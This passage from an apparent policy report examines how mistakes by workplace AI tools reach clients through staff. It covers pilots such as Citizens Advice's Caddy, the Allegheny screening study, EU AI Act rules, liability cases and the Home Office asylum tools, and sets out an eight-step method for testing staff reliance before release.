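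Not all of the other 20% of answers would have harmed someone, since a supervisor might correct a false statement or only add a phone number. Stanford Law School names two causes of the weaker answers: Caddy could search only two websites, which did not fully cover specialised welfare and debt questions, and it handled vague questions badly. Citizens Advice was considering adding more sources and follow-up questions. More sources would fill gaps, but they would also add pages that could go out of date or contradict each other.

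Like the debt charity's figures for its draft letters, the 80% figure shows only what reviewers accepted. Suppose supervisors never change a good answer. If they catch every faulty one, then 20% of Caddy's answers are faulty and none reaches advisers. If they catch only two in three, then 30% are faulty, and 10% of all answers are faulty but reach advisers with a supervisor's approval. The figure would be 80% in both cases, so someone would have to check a sample of the approved answers against the rules to tell them apart.

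Approving answers takes time from the office's most experienced people, who were already overstretched before Caddy was introduced. If a review takes two minutes and one answer in five needs a change, supervisors spend ten minutes for every answer they improve. If Caddy gets better and only one in 20 needs a change, they spend 40 minutes. The safety check therefore looks more wasteful as Caddy improves, even though each remaining error may do as much damage as before.

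Some advisers already wanted to approve answers themselves in low-risk cases, and Citizens Advice was exploring this for experienced staff. Advisers would then not have to wait for approval while a client is on the phone, but they would first have to recognise which cases are low-risk. A question about $200 from a brother sounds minor until the agency asks for several months of benefits back. Experience may not help enough, since it made little difference to caseworkers' scores in the Gosciak trial.

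### A chatbot that caseworkers seldom used

The 14-week Los Angeles pilot of Nava Labs' chatbot had 61 participants from six organisations. Caseworkers could use the chatbot's answers without a supervisor's approval, but those who tried it asked only one question a week or so, and use declined. Chen and colleagues found the heaviest users at sites where staff participated actively in training, managers kept encouraging them and colleagues helped one another. Offices with fast client intake used it more than those that work with the same people for a long time.

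Forty per cent of respondents would recommend the chatbot to colleagues. Its Net Promoter Score, the percentage of enthusiasts minus the percentage of critics, was 11, so about 29% were critics. Results on whether the chatbot made caseworkers' jobs less taxing were promising but inconclusive, partly because too few people answered the final survey.

The pilot did not measure whether clients received correct advice. Nava's headline claim that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40% is an estimate based on the separate Gosciak trial. The estimate therefore applies to caseworkers who see a suggestion beside every question, while those in the pilot saw one about once a week.

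The chatbot probably gave some wrong answers in those 14 weeks. At most about 40 of the 61 participants used it, so at 14 questions each it gave at most about 560 answers. If it was as accurate as on the trial's questions without answer options (76%), about 130 of those were wrong. Real questions may have been easier, and caseworkers may have caught many of the mistakes by opening the quoted sources. Nobody tracked which answers reached clients, so the absence of reported harm is weak evidence of how many clients received bad advice.

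### Screeners who overrode wrong scores

An accident in Pennsylvania provides better evidence that staff can resist a tool's errors in real work. In August 2016, Allegheny County gave a risk-scoring tool to the screeners who answer calls about suspected child abuse and neglect and decide whether to send someone to investigate. The tool, a statistical model rather than a language model, used public records to predict how likely a child was to come to the authorities' attention again or to be in care later, and it showed a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of going into care was high enough, a screener needed a supervisor's permission not to investigate.

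Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a fault had been feeding the model wrong data. For example, some database queries returned zero when a family did have a record. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the screeners had seen. Most were the same or close, but some were far off.

The screeners paid attention to the tool but did not always follow it. They investigated 71% of the cases that it should have flagged as highest-risk after the launch, up from 58% before. They investigated 66% of all the cases it flagged and 57% of those it flagged by mistake, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to turn down a flagged case.

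The screeners were much better at noticing when a score was too low than when it was too high. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who visited the families tended to agree with them, opening a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores in this range were too low, compared with 15% of the others. When a score was too high, the screeners clearly resisted it only at the top of the scale, so their judgement did less to protect families from unnecessary investigations than to protect children in danger.

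De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the screeners' success. The screeners heard the call and could look up the family's records, which were correct even when the model's inputs were not. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. And the tool gave only a number, with no explanation that they could adopt in place of their own reading of the records.

The study did not assign the errors at random, and its "true" score is what the model would have predicted with the right data, not the actual danger to the child. It also can't show how many of the wrongly flagged cases the screeners would have investigated without any score.

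It is also unclear how well the result carries over to retrieval assistants and summaries. These tools write sentences, often with reasons, and staff may use them to avoid reading the original. The Home Office's decision-makers have the transcript, just as the screeners had the call, but fewer of them will have learned the job without AI. Tuckett reports that 42% were leaving each year, typically after about 11 months. If that continues, most of them will soon have had the tools since they started.

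### What employees report about themselves

Surveys reach far more workplaces than pilots do. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, is the largest on this subject. Its workplace results cover more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. Of these workers, 66% reported having relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*), and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

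The University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) found that 51% of respondents in New Zealand had relied on unchecked output and 46% had made mistakes. In Australia, the figures were 57% and 59%. More Australians reported making mistakes than skipping the check, so at least some of them must have made a mistake despite believing that they always checked.

Press coverage made the result sound worse than it was. Desmarais (2025) reported in Euronews that most employees admit they don't fact-check AI results before using them at work. But an employee who checks every eligibility rule could still truthfully say they had relied on unchecked output if they once sent an AI-written meeting invitation without reading it. The percentage doesn't show how often people skip the check, whether the output was wrong, or whether anyone outside the organisation depended on it.

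The figure for mistakes is hard to interpret because it can include trivial errors that a colleague corrected in a minute, but leaves out every mistake the employee never discovered. Those undiscovered mistakes are the most likely to reach a client. For example, an adviser who still believes that gifts from relatives don't count would report no mistakes caused by AI.

Self-reports are more useful for showing what employees do openly and what they think of a tool. They are likely to understate behaviour that employees know is against the rules. In the Melbourne study, almost half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy, and the true share is probably higher. A manager who assumes that staff use only the approved tool and always check its output is probably wrong.

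A newer but much smaller survey covered asylum work specifically. In July 2025, while the policy search was reaching the last offices, Tuckett's inspectorate surveyed the Home Office's decision-makers, and 252 answered the questions on AI. Of these, 38% had used the policy search and 15% had used AI tools other than the department's two. Among the 138 who gave an opinion, 52% agreed that the AI tools they had used were accurate and relevant, and 15% disagreed. This result is less favourable than the pilot's, in which 79% were confident in the policy search, though the questions differed and some respondents were judging other tools.

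Beyond the survey, the inspectors found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in asylum interviews and decision letters, which a pilot of the approved tool would not have shown. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. They also said staff were less aware of the approved policy search tool because Copilot had arrived at about the same time.

The same survey suggests that everyday working conditions may be harder than those in a pilot. Only 9% of decision-makers agreed that two hours was enough for a thorough interview, and 84% thought senior managers put quantity ahead of quality. The department raised its productivity targets in July 2025. Decision-makers under that pressure have a stronger reason than trial volunteers to use a summary in place of the transcript, whatever the official instructions.

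### Why pilots report less harm than experiments

Pilots and experiments disagree less than their results suggest, because they measure different things. Experiments measure how a wrong answer affects someone who sees it, while pilots measure the average result of having the tool, across any errors and a much larger number of good answers. Even the poor chatbots in the Gosciak trial were a success by that average.

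Staff in pilots also see fewer wrong answers. The Home Office removed the faulty summaries it found, and supervisors at Citizens Advice corrected Caddy's answers. In the caseworker trial, by contrast, researchers deliberately showed people plausible mistakes. An ordinary office does neither, so the share of wrong answers its staff see should fall somewhere in between.

Staff usually choose when to consult a retrieval assistant, whereas an automatic summary appears whether or not they need it. In the experiment, wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, which caseworkers would probably not ask a chatbot at work. If the Los Angeles caseworkers consulted their chatbot only when they were stuck, a wrong answer would more often have failed to help them than replaced a correct answer of their own. The experiment may therefore exaggerate the danger of a chatbot that staff seldom open,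 and be a better guide to a tool that summarises every case.

Unlike experiments, pilots generally have no set of correct answers to check results against. The Home Office pilots lasted weeks and did not follow asylum cases to appeal, where claimants can wait a long time for a hearing. Tuckett found that, after a later change of computer system, the department could no longer tell its decision-making offices how appeals against their decisions had ended. If a faulty summary had led to a refusal that a judge later overturned, the staff who used the summary would probably not have found out.

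The Allegheny study avoids several of these problems. The errors were real, the staff were doing their normal work, and the researchers could later identify which scores had been wrong. Screeners resisted errors more than participants in most experiments do, but they still ordered investigations in more than half of the cases the tool had flagged by mistake. The county could learn this only because it had kept both the scores staff saw and the data needed to recalculate them, and had let outsiders publish the result.

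## Which rules cover harm that passes through an employee

Allegheny County let outsiders study its tool's mistakes. The law determines whether an organisation has to record such mistakes, report them or pay for them. As of December 2026, rules specific to AI impose few duties for tools that only advise staff, but older rules on negligence, data protection and government decisions already apply to what those staff do.

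### How EU law defines indirect harm

The European Union's AI Act includes harm that passes through a person in its definition of a serious incident. The definition covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

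The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that misreads a medical image, leading a physician to make a wrong diagnosis that harms the patient. The test of causation is whether the harm would have happened, or probably would have, without the AI's failure. If the adviser in the cash-gift case would have given the same wrong answer from memory, the tool did not cause the client's loss. It is often hard to establish afterwards what would have happened without the tool, as with the Amazon engineer.

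The draft excludes incidents that result from "unexpected errors by the system-users". An employee who believes a plausible wrong answer has made an error, but the experiments with caseworkers and physicians suggest that such errors should be expected. If a company called all of them unexpected, it would also have to exclude the Commission's own example of the physician.

The cash-gift case would probably not qualify even if it had happened in the EU. The client's health did not suffer, and the draft discusses harm to property mainly in terms of damage and repair. The draft would make infringements of fundamental rights reportable only if they are significant and large-scale. Under that threshold, one person's loan refusal caused by an incorrect credit score might not be reportable on its own, even though it is another of the draft's examples of indirect causation. If the same error affected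 enough people, it could qualify, but somebody would have to connect their cases.

### Medical devices and the OECD

Medical device regulators needed a concept of indirect harm long before language models. A laboratory test rarely injures anyone physically. If it misses a patient's infection, the harm comes when a doctor decides not to treat her. Without a concept of indirect harm, test makers could have blamed almost every injury on the doctor. EU guidance on medical devices uses "indirect harm" for harm that follows from a medical decision, or from action taken or not taken, on the basis of a device's information.

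The medical rules also treat users' mistakes differently. The European Commission notes that the EU's Medical Device Regulation counts "use-error due to ergonomic features" as an incident, along with inadequate information from the manufacturer. The regulation therefore treats a design that makes mistakes likely as part of the problem. The same approach would fit the case of the London surgery where a distracted employee saved the uncorrected version of an AI summary, if the software made that mistake easy.

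The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident more broadly, as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, including violations of human rights and harm to health, property or communities. The definition does not require serious harm or a high-risk system. If an event could have caused harm but did not, the OECD calls it an "AI hazard". A wrong answer from Caddy that a supervisor caught would be one.

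The OECD's broad definition is useful for collecting cases, but it does not oblige anyone to report them. The OECD's public monitor lists Meta's data exposure as an incident in *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*. Software wrote the entry, which the OECD says does not represent its official views. The entry counts the exposure itself as a realised harm, whereas Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data. The AI Act would probably not require anyone to report the same event as a serious incident, because answering engineers' technical questions is not in itself a high-risk use.

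### An asylum tool and a refund tool

The AI Act distinguishes a system's provider, which develops it or has it developed, from its deployer, which uses it. A government department that commissions a tool for its own staff can be both. The heaviest duties apply if the system is high-risk, which depends mainly on its intended purpose. A retrieval assistant for asylum policy and one for a shop's refund policy may run on identical software and make mistakes equally often, but the Act's rules for them differ greatly.

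The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help public authorities examine asylum applications. These systems are covered even when a human makes the decision, because the list expressly includes assistance. The list does not include refund advice. It probably does not include the benefits charity's tool either, since the entry on public benefits concerns systems that authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to assess eligibility.

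A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does not pose a significant risk of harm. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, it must meet one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of completed human work, detects patterns in decisions without replacing human assessment, or only prepares for an assessment. Another law firm, Freshfields, explains that providers themselves declare that their systems qualify.

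The asylum tool's provider would probably rely on the last condition, which covers preparatory work. The Act's preamble gives indexing and searching files as examples, so the condition could cover a tool that lists the relevant paragraphs of a country report. It is much harder to apply to a tool that writes, "Members of this group can live safely in the capital," because an official could adopt that sentence as part of the decision. The Commission wants the exemptions read narrowly and, according to Cuatrecasas, would deny them to any part of a larger AI system whose combined outputs materially influence an individual decision. A department that linked a policy search to automatic interview summaries would therefore have a weaker claim to the exemption.

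The provider must document why a system is exempt before releasing it, and national authorities can ask to see those reasons. The provider must also enter the system in an EU database, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, removed the short summary of the reasons from the entry.

The same amendment postponed most of the high-risk duties:

| | Assistant for asylum policy | Assistant for refund policy |
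|---|---|---|
| On the high-risk list | Yes, if it helps officials examine applications | No |
| Possible exemption | If its work is only preparatory | None needed |
| Duty towards staff in December 2026 | Support their AI literacy | Support their AI literacy |
| High-risk duties | From 2 December 2027, with longer for some existing systems | None |

The original date for listed uses was 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market before the new date come under the Act's high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amendment kept the original date for the duty to report serious incidents but postponed the article that classifies systems as high-risk. Because the duty covers only high-risk systems, neither assistant's provider is likely to have to report anything before December 2027.

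Once the high-risk duties apply, a deployer will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's logs. If the system helps to make decisions about people, the deployer will also have to tell them so. The provider will have to design the tool so that its overseers can understand its limits and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much, since general warnings changed little in some experiments.

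Organisations once had to ensure that staff who use AI had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The amended duty is weaker, because they must now take measures to support AI literacy but don't have to guarantee any particular level. They must consider the people on whom staff will use the system, so a shop that trains its employees should have its customers in mind too.

General office assistants are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a broadly marketed assistant as high-risk if its provider does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, especially where these are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising suggested otherwise. An authority that repurposed an ordinary office assistant to assess asylum claims could itself take on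 the provider's duties. These guidelines are not binding. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists them and the incident guidance as drafts in an overview that reflects the July amendment.

The list includes some systems that evaluate students or monitor employees, mainly to protect the person being evaluated. A training assistant that teaches recruits the wrong refund rule, but doesn't grade them, would normally fall outside the list, although its mistake could affect hundreds of customers.

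### Who answers for wrong advice

In many legal systems an employer is liable for harm that its staff wrongfully cause in the course of their work, a rule called vicarious liability in English. A client who sues over careless advice generally has to show that the organisation owed her a duty of care, that the advice fell below a reasonable standard, and that she lost money by reasonably relying on it. She doesn't need to prove, or even know, that the adviser used an AI tool.

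The tool can change whose carelessness matters. If the charity told advisers to use it and gave them no reason for doubt, a court might find that the adviser behaved reasonably. It could then ask whether the managers had tested the tool, kept its documents current and told staff when to check the source. If they had been careful too, the client might lose, because negligence law does not compensate people for mistakes made despite reasonable care. An organisation that pays compensation may try to recover the money from the tool's supplier, depending on their contract.

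There is no well-known judgment about an employee who repeated an internal tool's wrong answer, but a case about a public chatbot is similar. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement discounts. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him, and did not expect him to check the answer against the correct information elsewhere on the airline's website. An organisation would find it even harder to deny responsibility for a mistake that its own employee passed on.

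Professionals may also have a personal duty to check AI output. UK Human Rights Blog's *The Weekly Round Up* (2026) cites the 2026 High Court judgment in Cork v Smith as a cautionary case on lawyers' duty to verify information from AI. A benefits adviser or shop assistant has no equivalent professional code, so a court would have more room to decide how much checking was reasonable.

Claims against governments can fail even when the official was plainly wrong. In Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond (1990), a retired US Navy welder on a disability pension asked navy personnel staff how much he could earn without losing it. They told him the old rule and gave him an outdated leaflet. He worked overtime, earned too much and lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court held that the staff's mistake could not entitle him to money that the statute denied him. The error passed from an outdated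 document through an employee to a member of the public, though no software was involved.

By the same logic, the woman with the cash gift would probably have to repay the agency even if its own caseworker had misadvised her. She might have a claim against the charity, but few lawyers would take a case over a few hundred dollars.

### The opinion on the Home Office's tools

Britain is outside the EU and has no general AI law, so the dispute over its asylum tools depends on older legal principles. The campaign group Open Rights Group commissioned the legal opinion *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026) from the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. Much of it concerns public law, under which judges examine how an authority reached a decision rather than whether they would have made the same one.

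An official must consider all the relevant evidence, including the claimant's interview and conditions in the country concerned. The barristers argue that it is not enough for the AI tool to have processed a fact if the official never considered it. If a summary left out that the claimant had been tortured, and the official relied on the summary instead of the transcript, a court could quash the refusal. A court could also quash a decision based on a false statement in the summary, on the ground of a material error of fact.

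They also argue that the Home Office had to make adequate enquiries before adopting the tools. These should have included measuring how often each tool was wrong, whether it affected the quality of decisions, whether it treated groups differently, and whether a simpler alternative would save as much time. The department had published no error rate for the policy search.

One proposed alternative is a tool that labels the transcript, so that an official can see which paragraphs mention torture, but does not write a summary. Officials would still have to read those paragraphs. The Home Office's designers left references to the transcript out of the pilot version to keep it technically simple, which made its summaries harder to check.

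Their firmest conclusion is that fairness requires the department to tell claimants that it uses AI and to show them the output, and that failing to do so is likely to be unlawful. A claimant is best placed to notice errors in a summary of her own interview. They also see possible breaches of data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate and generally gives people a right to have errors corrected.

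The government's position is that a human decides. The Home Office wrote in its evaluation that the tools "do not, and cannot replace any part of the decision-making process". It said it does not tell claimants about them because the summary is an additional aid and the official must still review the full transcript. The barristers agree that the tools cannot lawfully replace part of the process, but suspect they do so in practice.

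A campaign group paid for the opinion, which is not a court judgment. It is also more cautious than the label "unlawful" suggests. The barristers accept that officials may use AI with suitable safeguards, and they did not find that the department had handed its decisions over to a machine. They see no problem of irrationality if an official properly considers all the original material, but they wrote in February 2026 that they had found no clear guidance telling officials to do this. The minister's statement in April that decision-makers must read all the evidence partly answers that criticism, but it does not answer the criticism about secrecy.

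Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office, replying to a parliamentary question from April, confirmed that it had not followed the principles in the government's own AI Playbook. The department cited the pilots in its explanation, but the government published the Playbook in February 2025, before either tool's full rollout. The barristers doubt that the Playbook as a whole is legally binding, but expect courts to consider it when judging whether a department acted reasonably.

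### Whether human review makes a tool low-risk

Those who regard advisory tools as low-risk reasonably argue that an official can reject a summary, has the original record and remains responsible for the decision. The Allegheny screeners, for example, overrode many wrong scores. If every tool that helps staff find a document had to meet the strictest rules, public bodies might keep using slower methods that also produce mistakes.

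Critics reply that this assumes the review works, which the experiments call into question. A duty to read the transcript doesn't guarantee that officials working under a production target will read it. The EU's exemption for preparatory tasks has a similar weakness. A provider can describe its tool as preparatory because a person will make the assessment, but the output may still influence that assessment, depending on how the person uses it.

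Defenders would need to show that officials with a faulty summary make decisions as sound as those of officials with no summary, at normal speed and with normal caseloads. Evidence that officials opened the transcript would help, but the summary can still influence how they read it. The Home Office's pilots could not settle this, because specialists had removed the summaries they judged faulty.

Critics would need to show that the tools' errors change real decisions, not only that people accept wrong suggestions in experiments. They would also need to show that the tools do more harm than the misreadings and oversights they prevent. A claimant who challenges a refusal needs to show only that something went wrong in her own case. But she would first have to find out that an official had used the tool, and the Home Office does not tell her.

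## How to test the whole path before a tool is released

Before any client depends on a tool's answers, an organisation can find out whether its staff catch the tool's mistakes. The eight steps below combine methods from medical device safety, experiments with staff, help-line audits and a US government programme that tests AI with ordinary users. The benefits charity from the cash-gift case is the example throughout.

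### Step 1: list what staff do with the answers

Medical device makers start with the actions that could hurt someone. In FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration calls an action a critical task if doing it wrongly, or not at all, could seriously harm the patient or the user. FDA's 2026 edition of the guidance has the same purpose. For an internal AI tool, the list has to include people who never touch it. The charity's might begin like this:

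| What the adviser does after a wrong answer | Who could lose | Worst likely result | Chance to put it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a client to leave a gift off the form | Her household | Repaying months of benefits | At renewal, if the agency asks |
| Tells a client she does not qualify | Her household | She never applies | Almost none, as there is no file |
| Does not ask about medical costs | An older or disabled client | A smaller benefit | At the next review |
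| Gives an old office address | The client | A wasted journey | The same day |

Engineers build such lists in two ways. In a failure mode and effects analysis, they take each step of a task and ask how it could go wrong and what would follow. In a fault tree analysis, they start from a harm and work back to everything that could cause it. The charity needs a fault tree analysis for clients who never apply, because a review of completed forms would miss them. Someone who starts from "an eligible family gets no benefits" will soon arrive at the adviser's answer as a possible cause.

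Severity should count for more than likelihood in deciding what to test first. The FDA recommends this for use errors because their probability is very hard to determine. The charity may not know how often advisers wrongly turn people away, but it knows that such a mistake could leave a family without food benefits for months.

The list will be incomplete, because people can only write down the dangers they think of. The FDA warns that many use errors are found only when someone simulates and observes the use of a device. Before finalizing the list, the charity should spend a day or two watching advisers use a prototype on old cases.

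### Step 2: measure how often staff are right without the tool

The charity takes a sample of real client questions and has two experts agree on the answer to each. It then gives the questions to advisers who do not have the tool. They should still be able to consult their usual manuals, search engines and colleagues, since those are the alternatives to the tool. This measures the advisers' accuracy without the tool for each type of question.

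Experts' opinions of what staff find easy are a poor substitute for testing staff. Gosciak and colleagues had specialists label food-benefit questions as easy, medium or hard, then relabelled them by how well caseworkers without a chatbot answered them. Only 61% of the questions first labelled easy and 52% of those labelled hard kept their labels.

To keep lucky guesses from making a question look easy, the charity can use half the advisers to sort the questions and the other half to measure accuracy.

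The test questions also have to resemble the work. Caseworkers in that study thought only about half of the questions reflected their day-to-day situations with clients. Old enquiries are more realistic, but they contain only what somebody thought to ask. The charity should add cases in which the right response is to ask a question, such as whether a 67-year-old client has medical bills.

### Step 3: measure the tool's accuracy by question type

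The tool then answers the same questions, each in several wordings that advisers might use. Graders count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately for each type of question. Testers also change rules in a copy of the knowledge base and check whether the tool still gives answers based on the old rules.

A bench test can make a tool look better or worse than it is. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe a pilot of the ARIA programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Five organisations submitted seven AI applications for tasks such as planning a trip or a meal. NIST put fixed questions to the applications, asked some people to try to make them fail, and let others use them much as they would in ordinary life.

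NIST (2025) scored each application from 0 to 10 on its risk of giving invalid or unreliable output. A travel planner scored 0.72 on the fixed questions but 2.36 with ordinary users. A meal planner did much worse on the fixed questions (6.30) than with ordinary users (2.80). The test had only five fixed questions about travel and eight about meals, and one of the meal questions asked for hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better". Few cooks would ask for that, which may explain some of the difference.

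### Step 4: run a seeded-error trial

The charity now needs to know what advisers do with the tool's mistakes. It randomly assigns advisers to work with or without the tool. In the group with the tool, each question should appear with a right answer for some advisers and a planted wrong answer for others. Otherwise, advisers might do worse with the wrong answers only because those questions were harder.

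The best wrong answers to plant are mistakes the tool made in step 3, because they are as plausible as the ones staff will meet. Gosciak and colleagues spread the wrong answers through their test at partly random positions so that participants could not predict the next one. In the first week of the test, one suggestion mentioned an answer "B" although the options had no letters, and four people saw it before the team corrected it. A rehearsal with a few advisers should catch errors like this.

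The test needs realistic time pressure. If advisers normally look things up with a client on the phone, someone should play the client and expect an answer. Evaluators should also record what advisers do, such as what they tell the client or enter on the form. In the ARIA pilot, NIST asked users how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, which measures intention rather than action.

The trial measures staff accuracy after the tool gives a right answer (r) and after it gives a wrong one (w). Averaging the two would hide the danger of wrong answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment that included 122 items on which a model had low confidence. The model was right on 46 and wrong on 76. Showing people the model's two most likely answers clearly improved their accuracy on the 46 but gave no meaningful gain on the 76, where people adopted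 wrong AI answers more often than not.

Comparing the two groups shows how much the tool changes accuracy, but not which advisers it misled. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that agreement with an AI does not reveal how its advice influenced someone, who may have reached the same answer alone. To separate these cases, evaluators can ask for an answer before showing the tool's and again afterwards. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names the four informative outcomes:

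| First answer | Tool's answer | Final answer | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |

For numerical answers, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* mentions weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their own estimate towards the tool's. Suppose an adviser estimates a monthly benefit of $180, the tool suggests $240, and he settles on $225. He has moved 45 of the 60 dollars between the two estimates, a weight of 0.75.

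Asking for a first answer makes people think before they see the tool's answer, which they may never do at work. The charity should therefore take r and w from the main trial, and use this version with a few extra advisers to understand why errors get through.

### When staff do better with the tool

These measurements fit into a simple formula. If the tool is right with probability p, staff accuracy with the tool is

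pr + (1 − p)w

The first term covers the questions the tool gets right, and the second those it gets wrong. Staff do better with the tool than without it if this exceeds their unaided accuracy, b. As long as r is greater than w, that happens when

p > (b − w) / (r − w)

This threshold can be calculated from the percentages that Gosciak and colleagues published, though they do not calculate it themselves. On easy questions, caseworkers were right 75% of the time unaided, 85.4% after a right suggestion and 29.7% after a wrong one. The break-even threshold is therefore (75 − 29.7) / (85.4 − 29.7), or about 81%. The table shows the same calculation for the other questions, along with the accuracy caseworkers would reach with a tool that is right 85% of the time.

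| Questions | Unaided accuracy | Break-even accuracy of the tool | Staff accuracy with an 85% accurate tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 81% | 77% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 56% | 71% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 17% | 60% |

Even a tool that is usually wrong would help staff on hard questions, because they get so few of those right on their own, but a tool that is right four times out of five would make them slightly less accurate on easy questions.

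Suppose caseworkers answer 10,000 easy questions with the 85% accurate tool. When the tool is right, on about 8,500 questions, staff accuracy rises by 10.4 points, which adds about 884 right answers. When it is wrong, on about 1,500, staff accuracy falls by 45.3 points, which removes about 680. At least 680 clients therefore receive wrong advice who would have received correct advice without the tool. The organisation would see only a net gain of about 204 right answers, or two percentage points, and might conclude that the tool was mildly helpful and harmless.

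The easy-question figures are uncertain because they are based on only four questions. The 10.4-point gain after right suggestions was not statistically significant, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way. At the top of that range, the break-even point would fall to about 66%, while at the bottom no tool would be accurate enough to help. The 75% baseline may also be too high, which would make the break-even point too high. The hard-question result is based on 20 questions and leaves much more room for error.

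The formula also assumes that r and w stay the same as the tool improves. That was roughly true of these caseworkers, but it may not hold for staff who use one tool for a year and grow complacent. The value of p has to be the tool's accuracy on the relevant type of question, since a tool that is 85% accurate overall may be more accurate on easy questions.

### Step 5: test whether later checks catch what staff miss

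The next test uses the advice that staff gave in step 4. Evaluators mix the wrong advice with correct advice and send both to supervisors through the normal channel. They record how many errors the supervisors catch, how much correct advice they make worse, and whether the corrections appear in the final letter or record. Checking for the correction there would have revealed the false diagnosis in the London surgery.

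A check needs to be tested too, as an audit of Canada's tax agency shows. Agency staff review recorded calls and grade them. For *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), the Office of the Auditor General of Canada checked a sample of these reviews. Agency reviewers had rated every business-tax call in the sample accurate and complete, but the auditors judged 90% accurate and only 50% complete. One reviewer had marked a call as accurate after assessing a single answer, although the other answers were wrong. The sample contained only 51 reviews across three subjects, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

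The number of wrong answers that reach clients is the number of questions, multiplied by the share staff get wrong and by 1 − c, where c is the share of wrong answers that supervisors catch. In the example of 10,000 easy questions, staff give 2,500 wrong answers without the tool and about 2,295 with it. If supervisors normally catch half, 1,250 reach clients without the tool. If supervisors begin to consult the same tool and catch only 40%, about 1,377 get through, so clients are worse off even though the advisers are more accurate. The benefit disappears once the supervisors' catch rate drops below about 46%.

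The test should compare supervisors who use the tool with supervisors who check against the original rules. Both groups will probably do better in the test than in their normal work, because they will see many more errors than usual and know that someone is interested in the results.

The charity must also weigh how much harm each mistake does. In the same example, before any later check, the tool adds 884 right answers and removes 680. If losing a right answer harms a client on average more than 1.3 times as much as gaining one helps, clients are worse off overall. An average can also hide severe harm, so the charity should report critical questions separately and not let hundreds of correct office addresses offset one family that never applies.

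### Step 6: make test calls

Evaluators now make test calls with questions from the list, because nobody has yet heard what the client hears. The charity should settle the correct answers beforehand and spread the calls to match normal traffic, as US auditors from GAO did when they called Medicare's help line. It should also decide whether an incomplete answer counts as wrong. Medicare's managers objected that GAO had counted incomplete answers as inaccurate, and GAO replied that it had required only the minimum needed to avoid misleading callers.

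Evaluators can then compare each call with the tool's log. Advisers may introduce errors when they simplify the tool's answers, and they have to simplify a good deal. Chen and colleagues found that the caseworker chatbot in Los Angeles wrote at a 10th- to 12th-grade reading level, well above the recommended 8th grade. A caller should therefore write down both the adviser's words and what a client would do after the conversation.

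The results depend heavily on the choice of questions. Between February and May 2025, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada placed 167 calls to the Canada Revenue Agency. Staff answered general questions about individual taxes accurately only 17% of the time, compared with 54% for business taxes and 56% for benefits. The agency's reply, *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025), pointed out that the 17% came from 50 calls and that general enquiries make up only about a fifth of all calls. The agency said its own monitoring of more than 100,000 recordings a year showed 92% accuracy.

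Both figures can be accurate measures of different things. If each call counts once, the margin of error for 50 calls runs from roughly 9% to 30%, which is wide but far below 92%. The auditors also listened to recordings of real calls and rated 93% of answers about individual taxpayers' own accounts as accurate. If a fifth of calls are general and staff get 17% of those right and 93% of the others, overall accuracy is about 78%. In the recordings, though, staff answered 50% of general questions accurately, on what was probably only about ten calls. Using that rate would raise overall accuracy to about 84%.

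The charity should likewise weight its results by how often clients ask each question. It should also publish the result for each question beside the average, because an adviser's accuracy about opening hours doesn't help a client who asks about gift income.

### Step 7: run the tool beside existing practice

Planted errors and invented callers cannot reproduce every real case, so the charity can first run the tool silently. Advisers work as before while the tool drafts an answer that nobody sees until the case is over. If the tool disagrees with the adviser on 200 of 1,000 questions, experts can check those 200 and a sample of the other 800, since the tool and the adviser will sometimes have made the same mistake. This tests the tool on real questions without its answers reaching clients, but it can't show how advisers would have reacted to the drafts.

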